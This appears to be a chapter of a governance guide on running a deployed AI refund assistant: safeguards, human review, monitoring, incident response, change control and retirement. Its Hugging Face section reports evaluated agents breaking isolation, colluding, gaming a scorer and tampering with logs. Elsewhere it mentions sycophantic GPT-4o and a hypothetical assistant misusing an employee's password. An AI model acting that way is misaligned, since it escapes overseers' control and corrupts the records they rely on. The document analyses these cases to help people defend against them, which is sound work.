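or about 5%, which is 50 times the first estimate. A fourth check of the same kind would barely help. The retailer also could not discover the problem by testing each check separately, because each would miss 10% in either case.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that examine the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

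share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checks that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Security guides often recommend stacking safeguards on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier work that had measured whether that was true for any pair. They put seven safeguards around two small, older models. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the safeguards together let more through than the researchers would have predicted from measuring each one alone. Much of the overlap in mistakes arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. The percentages won't apply to a current system, but the assumption that mistakes are unrelated needs checking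 there too.

Wrongful blocks also add up. Three checks that each wrongly stop 1% of honest customers will together stop about 3%, if their mistakes are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of their seven safeguards to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They predicted that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Those prompts were probably harder to judge than a typical message to a shop, but a deployer should still measure wrongful refusals on the whole stack.

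Checks that use different information are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, a plausible but false story may get past every model that reads the same messages, but it doesn't affect the warehouse's scan of returned items.

### Approving each action or supervising the system

A person can be one of the layers in two main ways. They can approve each action before it happens, often called "human in the loop", or watch the system as it acts and step in if needed, called "human on the loop".

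Approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as closing a customer's account. Supervision suits frequent actions that the supervisor has time to reverse. If refunds leave the bank within seconds, a shift leader who is watching cannot stop them. Holding each payment for an hour would give the shift leader time to cancel a suspicious batch.

As programmers gain experience with AI agents, they tend to stop reading every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum for investment professionals, reproduces findings from an Anthropic study of its own programming agent. Experienced users approved more actions automatically than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

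People may also give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of an agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. Some of this difference has other causes, since most single actions are safe and a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Still, a person can more easily judge whether a plan makes sense when they see all of it than when they see one command at a time. The retailer could ask an employee to approve a new rule for lamp refunds instead of 300 separate refunds.

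### What reviewers need

Reviewing every conversation is usually unrealistic. At two minutes each, reviewing 100,000 conversations takes about 3,330 hours. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, the retailer needs 21 reviewers, with no allowance for holidays or breaks. At $20 an hour, their wages come to about $67,000 a month, more than the $40,000 that the retailer would lose in wrong refunds with no safeguards.

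A narrower review is affordable:

| What people review | Cases a month | Hours at two minutes each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | 100,000 | 3,333 | 21 |
| Every refund claim | 12,000 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Large, disputed or flagged claims | 3,000 | 100 | 0.6 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 33 | 0.2 |

The retailer should probably choose the last two rows together. The random sample is there to find problems that nobody thought to flag.

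Monthly averages hide busy hours. If 60 claims an hour arrive between six and ten in the evening, and each takes two minutes to review, every hour brings two hours of work. A single reviewer would fall behind by 30 claims an hour and have 120 waiting at ten o'clock. Most people in that position start to read faster. The retailer can put two reviewers on the evening shift or tell customers to expect an answer in the morning, but it shouldn't let the review time shrink from two minutes to 20 seconds without anyone deciding that it should.

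To make good use of two minutes, reviewers also need to see the customer's own words, the photograph and the delivery record, ideally before they see what the assistant recommends. NIST warns that a model may give plausible but false reasons for a wrong answer, which can mislead people further. Anthropic applied the same caution to its automatic check, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead to a wrong approval.

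Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the assistant. If they have to write a report to the head of customer service each time they do so, most will click "approve" instead. Managers should not rate reviewers by how many claims they clear an hour, or treat every disagreement as a delay.

Finally, reviewers have to know the job. In MP-3.4-004, NIST recommends keeping tests of human proficiency separate from tests of what the AI can do. A good score for the assistant and its reviewer together may mean the assistant is good and the reviewer adds nothing. The retailer could give each new reviewer 50 old claims with known outcomes, without the assistant's recommendations, and let them review live claims only if they do well.

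### Over-reliance

Even well-equipped reviewers may trust a system too much. NIST calls excessive deference to automated systems automation bias, and warns that it can grow as the technology becomes more reliable. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when an AI agent asked for permission to run it. The 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks alongside Anthropic's agent, and once in each session the experimenters replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

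Combining the automatic check with the testers would have helped very little. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to spot as well.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in showing that its automatic check works. The testers also knew they were in a test environment and had none of their own work to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. But Anthropic found a difference in real use too. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to the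 two modes, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots fits this pattern, because people using the chatbots did worse than the chatbots did alone. The 106 experiments date from before 2024, so they used much weaker AI systems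 than today's.

On this evidence, a reviewer is most useful when they know something the assistant doesn't. An employee who rereads the customer's message and looks at the same photograph will probably add little, but one who can call the warehouse, or remembers that a batch of these lamps arrived cracked in March, may have good reason to change the decision.

With staff checks as the only safeguard, the retailer would lose about $8,000 a month if reviewers caught 80% of wrong refunds, as assumed earlier, but about $34,600 if they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. Judging a refund is very different from judging a system command, so the retailer's catch rate could be much higher than 13.6%, but the retailer has to measure it. Each month it could add 50 false claims to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 40, the catch rate is 80%,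 give or take 11 percentage points. The retailer should tell reviewers that it runs these tests, which may also keep them more alert.

People can also trust a system too little. NIST notes that experts may be needlessly averse to generative AI and so lose its benefits. An employee who overrules every refusal will pay many false claims. In MS-4.2-004, NIST recommends recording when people override the system and investigating why. The retailer has reason to talk to a reviewer who never overrides the assistant, and to one who overrides it half the time.

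### Training, notices and appeals

Reviewers learn more from the system's actual mistakes than from a general course on AI. A useful hour of training at the retailer might consist of 20 real claims, six of which the assistant got wrong, and a discussion of how a reviewer could have spotted the errors. NIST's action MP-3.4-006 also involves operators in testing that includes crises and ethically sensitive situations. An example would be a customer who says, while complaining about a mattress, that they no longer want to live. The assistant should hand over that conversation immediately, and employees should know in advance what to do.

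The retailer should use the claims hidden in the queue to check whether training helps reviewers catch more of them. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 before the training and 31 after it, the training has not visibly worked, even if everyone attended and passed a quiz.

Customers need to know what they are dealing with too. In GV-5.1-002, NIST recommends giving users information about a generative AI system before they interact with it, especially where the risks are greater. MP-5.1-003 leaves more to judgment, asking organisations to weigh the purpose of a disclosure, its audience, the size of the risk and how often to repeat it. A line under every message that AI can make mistakes is true, but customers will soon stop reading it. This would be more useful at the start of a chat:

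> This is an automated assistant. It can refund up to $50. An employee decides larger claims. You can type "person" at any time to reach one.

NIST also recommends testing user instructions with real users (MS-2.8-004). The retailer could ask 20 customers two questions after a chat: who decided their claim, and how would they challenge the decision? If 12 don't know, the notice needs rewriting.

Customers who receive a wrong decision need a way to challenge it, because a notice doesn't correct the decision. The AI RMF calls for ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and GV-3.2-004 calls for thorough instructions on how to use them. The retailer already lets customers appeal a refusal to an employee. Every refusal should state the reason and link to the appeal process, and someone who did not handle the original claim should decide the appeal within a few days. If customers file 300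 appeals a month and each takes 15 minutes, handling them would take 75 hours a month, or about half of one person's working time.

The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. If the assistant wrongly refuses 240 customers and a fifth of them appeal, the retailer hears from 48. The other 192 may include those who find it hardest to complain, such as people who write in a second language. NIST suggests checking whether people know the feedback channels exist (MS-3.3-005). The retailer can also have an employee review a random sample of unappealed refusals and, if many were wrong, contact the customers and pay them.

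Customers should also be able to appeal without using the assistant. An appeal button at the end of the chat doesn't help a customer whose message was blocked by a filter or who can't sign in. A phone number on the returns page would help in either case, as long as an employee answers it.

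## Monitoring, incident response, change and retirement

When a claim mentions an injury, the retailer's refund assistant must pass it to an employee. It did so every time in 1,000 realistic test conversations. Suppose it still has a fault that appears in one conversation out of 10,000. When a customer describes an injury indirectly ("the bookcase came down on my son, but he's fine now"), the assistant treats the message as an ordinary damage claim and pays the refund.

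A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The retailer would have needed about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before release. When the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, the fault occurs about ten times a month. Release therefore begins a new stage of measurement, with far more conversations than any test and with customers who have real problems.

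### What to monitor

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six kinds, which the retailer could apply like this:

| Kind of monitoring | What the retailer could track |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of sampled decisions that were right |
| Operational | Delays, lost connections, cost per conversation |
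| Human factors | Overrides by employees, appeals, customers who give up |
| Security | Attempts to open other people's orders |
| Compliance | Refunds paid after the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers who write in a second language lose more claims |

As in the tests before release, the retailer should record the assistant's actions as well as its replies. Each conversation also needs one reference number that appears in every component's log. Otherwise the model, payment and warehouse logs may each record part of what happened, with no way to match them. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs among the main obstacles to monitoring.

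Complaints and ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose 5% of a retailer's 100,000 customers are unhappy, and 10% of those fill in a survey, compared with 1% of the rest. The retailer gets 500 unhappy responses and 950 happy ones, so 34% of responses are unhappy, almost seven times the true share. A sudden rise in that figure may still indicate that more customers are unhappy, provided that customers' survey habits haven't changed.

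Use can also change while the system stays the same. Customers who found the assistant helpful with refunds may start asking it how much weight a shelf can hold. NIST's action MG-2.3-001 covers procedures for detecting unanticipated uses. A monthly list of the most common new topics would be a reasonable start.

For many systems, the hardest part of monitoring is finding out which outputs were wrong. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct answers are often late, expensive or unobtainable. The retailer's case is fairly easy, because warehouse staff eventually open the box and see whether the lamp is cracked. A company whose chatbot gives careers advice may never learn whether the advice was good.

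### Samples and alarms

If employees review 1,000 random conversations a month and find mistakes in 20, the estimated error rate is 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. A sample this size is large enough to detect a doubling of errors, but it's no better than the original test at finding the bookcase fault, because it has only about a 10% chance each month of including a conversation with that fault.

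The retailer can find rare faults by searching every conversation for signs of trouble. Software could look for words such as "fell", "hospital" and "stitches" in chats that ended in an ordinary refund. If it flags 300 conversations a month, employees can read them in ten hours. If the search catches seven of the ten bookcase conversations, the retailer will probably discover the fault in the first month. The retailer still needs the random sample to find dangers that nobody thought to search for.

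An alarm needs a normal level to compare with. Suppose employees review 100 refund decisions a day and usually overrule five of them. If the assistant got worse and the rate doubled to ten, the retailer would want to know quickly. But chance alone will produce some bad days:

| Alarm sounds when daily overrides reach | False alarms while nothing is wrong | Average wait once the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
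| 9 | About two a month | 1.5 days |
| 12 | About one in eight months | 3.4 days |

The retailer has less than four days to notice and stop a refund trick before it exceeds the directors' loss limit, so it should choose nine and accept two false alarms a month. It should not make the same choice for 40 measures, because employees who received 80 false alarms a month would soon ignore every alarm.

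Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to do once a monitor detected something odd. Every alarm should therefore have a named person who responds to it and a first step for them to take, such as reading the last 20 overruled decisions. The retailer should also test its alarms by feeding in a day of invented bad results and seeing whether anybody reacts.

Managers can spoil a good measure by rewarding people for improving it. If the head of customer service earns a bonus for reducing complaints, the easiest way to get it is to make the complaints page harder to find. People whose rewards don't depend on the measures should choose them and check them from time to time.

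### Monitoring and privacy

The details that make the bookcase message useful are also private, because they describe a child, an injury and something that happened in a family's home. Anthropic has a tool for studying conversations in bulk, and its creators, whom Rao and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail.

A common way to protect privacy is to report only topics raised by a minimum number of people. If the retailer set that number at 20, its reports would never include a fault that affects ten customers a month. A better method is to have software search the full text, hide names and contact details, and show an employee only the flagged conversations. The retailer can then log who opened each one and why.

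Rao and colleagues cite work on AI agents showing that the times and details in an incident report can reveal a user's identity even if the report contains no names.

Deleting old transcripts also protects customers, but it destroys evidence. If the retailer keeps transcripts for three months and finds the fault after four, the records of about ten families will be gone. The retailer may reasonably accept this, since keeping every conversation for years would put far more people at risk if the data were stolen. It should keep transcripts longer only if they are connected with an open claim or an incident.

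### What counts as an incident

Under Appendix A.1.8 of NIST's Generative AI Profile, an AI incident occurs when an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributes, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: harm to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident can affect one person or build up across many, as when a system discriminates against a group.

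NIST, NSA and CISA's joint guide from October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a narrower event, the "SI control incident". It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and those actions compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The actions don't have to harm outsiders. If an attacker told the agent to act, the event doesn't count, although it may still be a cybersecurity incident.

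| Event at the retailer | AI incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tricks the assistant into paying a false claim | Yes, harm to property | No, the customer instructed it |
| The assistant finds an employee's password and uses it to settle a valid claim faster | Not unless somebody is harmed | Yes |
| It tries to use the password, and the software blocks it | No | No, but it is a near-miss |
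| It misses an injury, and the bookcase stays on sale and hurts another child | Yes, indirect harm to health | Doubtful, since it only misread a message |

A retailer should record all four. Near-misses are especially useful because nobody has been hurt yet.

A security team that looks only for attackers will miss many AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The analysis predates today's agents and covers only incidents that journalists noticed, so it doesn't establish the current proportion. But it is a good reason to include customer service, legal and product safety staff in the response team.

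### From the first report to the review

An employee reading flagged conversations finds three customers who describe the same bookcase falling over. One child needed stitches. The employee files a report, for which NIST suggests a minimum set of fields in action GV-4.3-002:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System ID | Refund assistant, 0412 |
| Title | Injuries handled as damage claims |
| Reporter | Evening shift leader |
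| System or source | August model, instructions version 14 |
| Date reported | Thursday |
| Date of incident | Earliest known case, three weeks ago |
| Description | Assistant paid refunds and did not alert an employee |
| Impacts | One child treated in hospital; bookcase still on sale |
| Stakeholders affected | Three families; everyone who owns the bookcase |

"Data Reported" in the Profile is probably a typo for "Date Reported". The retailer would benefit from adding a severity field, since the list has none.

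**Severity.** The October guide recommends severity scores but leaves designing a scale to future work. The retailer uses three levels. A single wrong refund goes on a weekly list. Repeated mistakes against one group of customers go to the head of customer service the same day. An injury, a disclosure of private details or an agent acting beyond its permissions goes to a director within an hour, and the shift leader can pause the system before calling.

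**Containment.** The aim is to stop further harm without causing more elsewhere. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance, based on what an organisation can isolate without breaking its service and the consequences of doing nothing. Under its tree, the retailer can send one kind of conversation to employees, pause all refunds, or switch the assistant off. Here the first option is enough, so employees take every conversation about bookcases. The retailer also stops selling the bookcase involved.

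**Evidence.** Before anyone repairs the assistant, the engineers save the transcripts and the versions of the model, instructions and filters. They then have to reproduce the fault, which is hard because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If the model misses the injury in 20% of attempts, an engineer who tries once has an 80% chance of not seeing the fault, and needs 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

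**Correction.** The retailer's first task is to find the affected families. At ten a month, the remaining three months of transcripts should include about 30 of them, so a search that finds only 12 has missed some. To reach families whose transcripts are gone, the retailer can use its sales records to write to everyone who bought the bookcase. The engineers also change the instruction from "mentions an injury" to "describes anything that fell on, cut or burned a person", and test the new version on 200 indirect descriptions.

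**Notice.** The families need to know what happened, and other owners need to know how to attach the bookcase to a wall. The retailer also tells the model's developer, whose other customers may have the same problem. Action MG-2.4-003 includes giving stakeholders a timeline for fixing the problem.

**Review.** MG-4.2-002 recommends a post-mortem to find root causes. The retailer's employees discover that the people who wrote the 1,000 test conversations used the word "injured" in every one that involved an injury. They would have missed this if they had concluded only that the model misread the message. Under MG-4.3-001, they separately check whether the response worked, and find that the shift leader spent 40 minutes looking for a director's telephone number.

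### The Hugging Face break-in

The same steps are much harder when the system can act against the people investigating it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No customers were using the agents yet, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to study how the agents had behaved. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and reported on the study in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

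Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reported that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that roughly 700 agents coordinated to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

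Several lessons apply to organisations that will never train a model. Someone who had reviewed the agents one at a time would probably have underestimated what they could do together, so an operator with many agents has to monitor the traffic between them. Logs are useful evidence only if the agent can't alter them. An incident may also harm people with no connection to the organisation, and they need to know whom to call. A readiness questionnaire from the security training organisation SANS includes a question about whether a company's response plan would cover a supplier's internal test breaking into its systems, which few retailers are likely to have planned for.

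The investigation was also limited to the period OpenAI set, 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, so there is no reason to dismiss their account. But they were studying behaviour, and six days is little time to establish why the agents acted as they did.

METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial investigations to give the public the basic facts. Splitting the work this way seems sensible, since an affected company needs to know within days what the intruder reached, while investigators can take longer to establish the role of training.

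### The ten practices of October 2026

OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had also disclosed that models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October, with ten voluntary practices in five stages:

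| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

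The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. Under the first practice, operators apply least privilege and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the security around them. The second practice includes drills, outside auditors and a way for third parties to report incidents.

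The fourth practice is important because developers now depend on AI for monitoring. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. CyberScoop reports that the guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. The guidance also recommends that executives personally take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has explained the risks to them.

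Most of this would be excessive for a furniture retailer, but the seventh practice requires few resources and is easy to neglect. The retailer already has such a rule for pauses over suspected fraud and can extend it to every other fault.

NIST is also working on guidance for a wider range of organisations. On 2 November it published Internal Report 8621, on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. The accompanying notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The planned work includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying which tasks belong to developers, deployers and users. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces that guide back to 1991. NIST revised it in 2025, so organisations already have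 a tested process for attacks, but they have much less guidance for harm that a system causes without being attacked.

### Whom to tell

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, distinguishes continuing exchanges of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents to a government body. For example, a retailer that tells its trade association about a new refund trick is sharing information, and can do so before it is sure of the facts. A formal report usually has a deadline, a required form and legal consequences.

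When NIST wrote the Profile in 2024, it found no formal channels for reporting AI incidents in general. Public databases existed, but their operators chose incidents case by case, some by the amount of media coverage. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops still complained about dependence on the news and a lack of incentives to report. An organisation that discloses its failures may be sued and lose customers, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

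Laws on particular industries or harms already apply, whether or not AI was involved. Action MG-4.3-003 mentions US rules on health data breaches and automated vehicle crashes. The retailer may have to report its dangerous bookcase under product safety law, even though no law requires a report about its assistant.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a monitoring plan. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers where relevant, rather than wait for complaints.

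Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report one to the authorities of the country where it happened, as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or reasonably could have. The 2024 text also sets outer limits, counted from when the provider learns of the incident:

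| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

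These duties depend on the rules that define high-risk systems, and the Commission has proposed postponing those rules. The retailer's refund assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but a system that used the same model to rank job applicants would be.

### Controlling changes

Incidents often begin with a change meant to improve the system. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the model had become excessively flattering and would endorse foolish or harmful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

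According to OpenAI, its usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and released the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said it would be willing to block a release because of testers' impressions, even if the measurements were favourable.

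The retailer could repeat this mistake on a small scale. If it chose new instructions by customer ratings, it would probably end up with an assistant that agrees with everybody and pays too many claims. Ratings should be one measure among several, and a tester's unease should be enough to delay a change until someone has investigated.

Change control means that nobody alters a working system without a record of what they changed, why, who approved it and how to undo it. This applies to the model, the instructions and the data. The last is easy to overlook. A lawyer who corrects a sentence in the returns policy may not realise that this also changes what the assistant tells 100,000 people. The amount of checking can depend on the change:

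| Change | What the retailer repeats |
|---|---|
| New greeting | A quick look at ten conversations |
| Returns period goes from 30 days to 60 | All saved questions about deadlines, with new correct answers |
| New version of the model | The full saved set, then a small release |
| Assistant gains the power to rebook deliveries | The impact assessment, the hazard analysis and the approval |

Making one change at a time helps engineers find the cause when something goes wrong, but small changes add up. Suppose the retailer's assistant has an error rate of 2%, and each of 20 updates raises it by 0.1 percentage points. On a saved set of 500 conversations, each update adds half an error on average, which is too small to detect. Together, the updates double the error rate to 4%. The retailer should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally approved, as well as with last week's.

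It also has to keep the old model version, instructions and data together so it can restore them as a set. Reversing a change doesn't undo the effects it has already had. The retailer can restore last week's instructions in a minute, but can't easily recover the refunds the assistant paid in between.

### Retirement

Eventually the retailer replaces the assistant or decides it isn't worth keeping. Action GV-1.7-001 calls for protocols to make sure a generative AI system can be deactivated when necessary. GV-1.7-002 lists factors to consider when retiring a system, including data, dependent systems, open-source components and users' emotional entanglement with it.

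The assistant's passwords and keys to the order database and the payment software remain valid after the retailer closes the chat window, until someone cancels them. Context AI had already shut down its product when it learned of the stolen tokens. When it retires the assistant, the retailer should work through its component list and cancel every permission, including those it gave to suppliers.

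The retailer has to keep some data, such as records of disputed refunds, which it may need in court. It should delete the rest, including the copies in backups, in saved test sets and at suppliers.

Other systems may depend on the assistant in ways that everyone has forgotten. For example, the warehouse might plan its evening shift from the assistant's daily count of returns. If the assistant is shut down and the count falls to zero, the warehouse would send workers home even though parcels are still arriving. One way to find such dependencies is to switch the assistant off for an hour on a quiet morning and see who reports a problem.

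Customers need notice too. MG-2.4-001 covers telling people why the system is being retired, what they can use instead and whom to contact. A customer halfway through a claim shouldn't have to start again with an employee who has no record of it.

Some users will miss a companion chatbot when it is retired, though few would miss a refund assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. A deployer whose system offers company or emotional support should expect this reaction, announce the retirement date well in advance, let people save their conversations, and make sure anyone in distress can reach a person.

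When a system is dangerous, the deployer can't give users a long farewell. If a support chatbot starts encouraging self-harm, the deployer has to stop it that day, and so must already have a farewell message written and staff ready to answer replies. Users' attachment to the system may also be part of the danger, because those most upset by its removal may be those who relied most on its advice.

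## Whether the practices are followed and reduce harm

The retailer now has rules for its refund assistant from the first proposal to retirement. One rule requires an employee to approve every refund over $50. Employees may still approve claims without reading them, and even if they do read them, just as many refunds may go wrong. Suppose 80% of retailers adopt a set of practices, half of those carry them out as written, and harm falls by 20% where they do. Across all retailers, harm would fall by only 8% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). There is plenty of published evidence on whether practices are adopted, less on whether they are carried out, and very little on whether they reduce harm.

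### What companies report about themselves

Many of the figures on adoption come from firms that sell AI advice or software. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for *The state of AI* (2025). Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed everything it produced before use. About as many said employees checked 20% of it or less. Each respondent answered for a whole organisation and may not have known what other departments did. A figure higher than 27% would not necessarily be better, because staff who must review everything may only skim it.

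IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had a data breach. IBM, which sells AI governance software, sponsored the research, and the Ponemon Institute carried it out. Of the organisations, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI tools, so only about 13% of the sample had a policy and made these checks.

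IBM also reported that 97% of the organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weak evidence that access controls prevent incidents, because there is no comparison group. If 97% of organisations without an incident also lacked them, the controls may have made no difference.

### The record of US federal agencies

Federal agencies offer a better test because they must publish an inventory of their AI uses, and outsiders can compare one version with the next. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which ordered agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before release, an impact assessment, monitoring for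 harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop the use. The rules cover all AI, including older technology such as facial recognition, so the results are only indirect evidence about generative AI.

The Biden administration had imposed similar requirements in March 2024. Agencies obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 of the riskier uses in that year's inventory, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). When the new deadline passed, reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their inventories:

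| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, and had paused or ended uses that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as unfinished and had no completed independent review |
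| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect, since agencies withdrew uses and filled in missing records. But a completed field doesn't show that an agency followed the practice it describes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an advocacy group that reviewed the first year under the memorandum, described it as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice."

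An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use of AI is not high-impact. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, of which 12% were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies had presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Adding those back would raise the share to about 15%, close to the 16% that agencies had put in the equivalent categories a year earlier. The two years are hard to compare because the definition changed and NASA added about 400 uses, mostly by reporting research it had previously left out.

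Some of the relabelling is probably right, since few people would call an office writing aid a threat to anyone's rights. But whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision is hard to judge. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to decide whether an AI system is part of a decision at all. An official who reads an AI summary of an application and then rejects it can always say that the summary was not the main reason. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The EU AI Act, by contrast, treats recruitment as high-risk.

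Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader, in use since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that exempts limited trials from the minimum practices. It also deleted the reader's safeguard entries, all marked "in-progress". Among the better changes, the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired a score it had used since 2019 to predict which immigrants might abscond.

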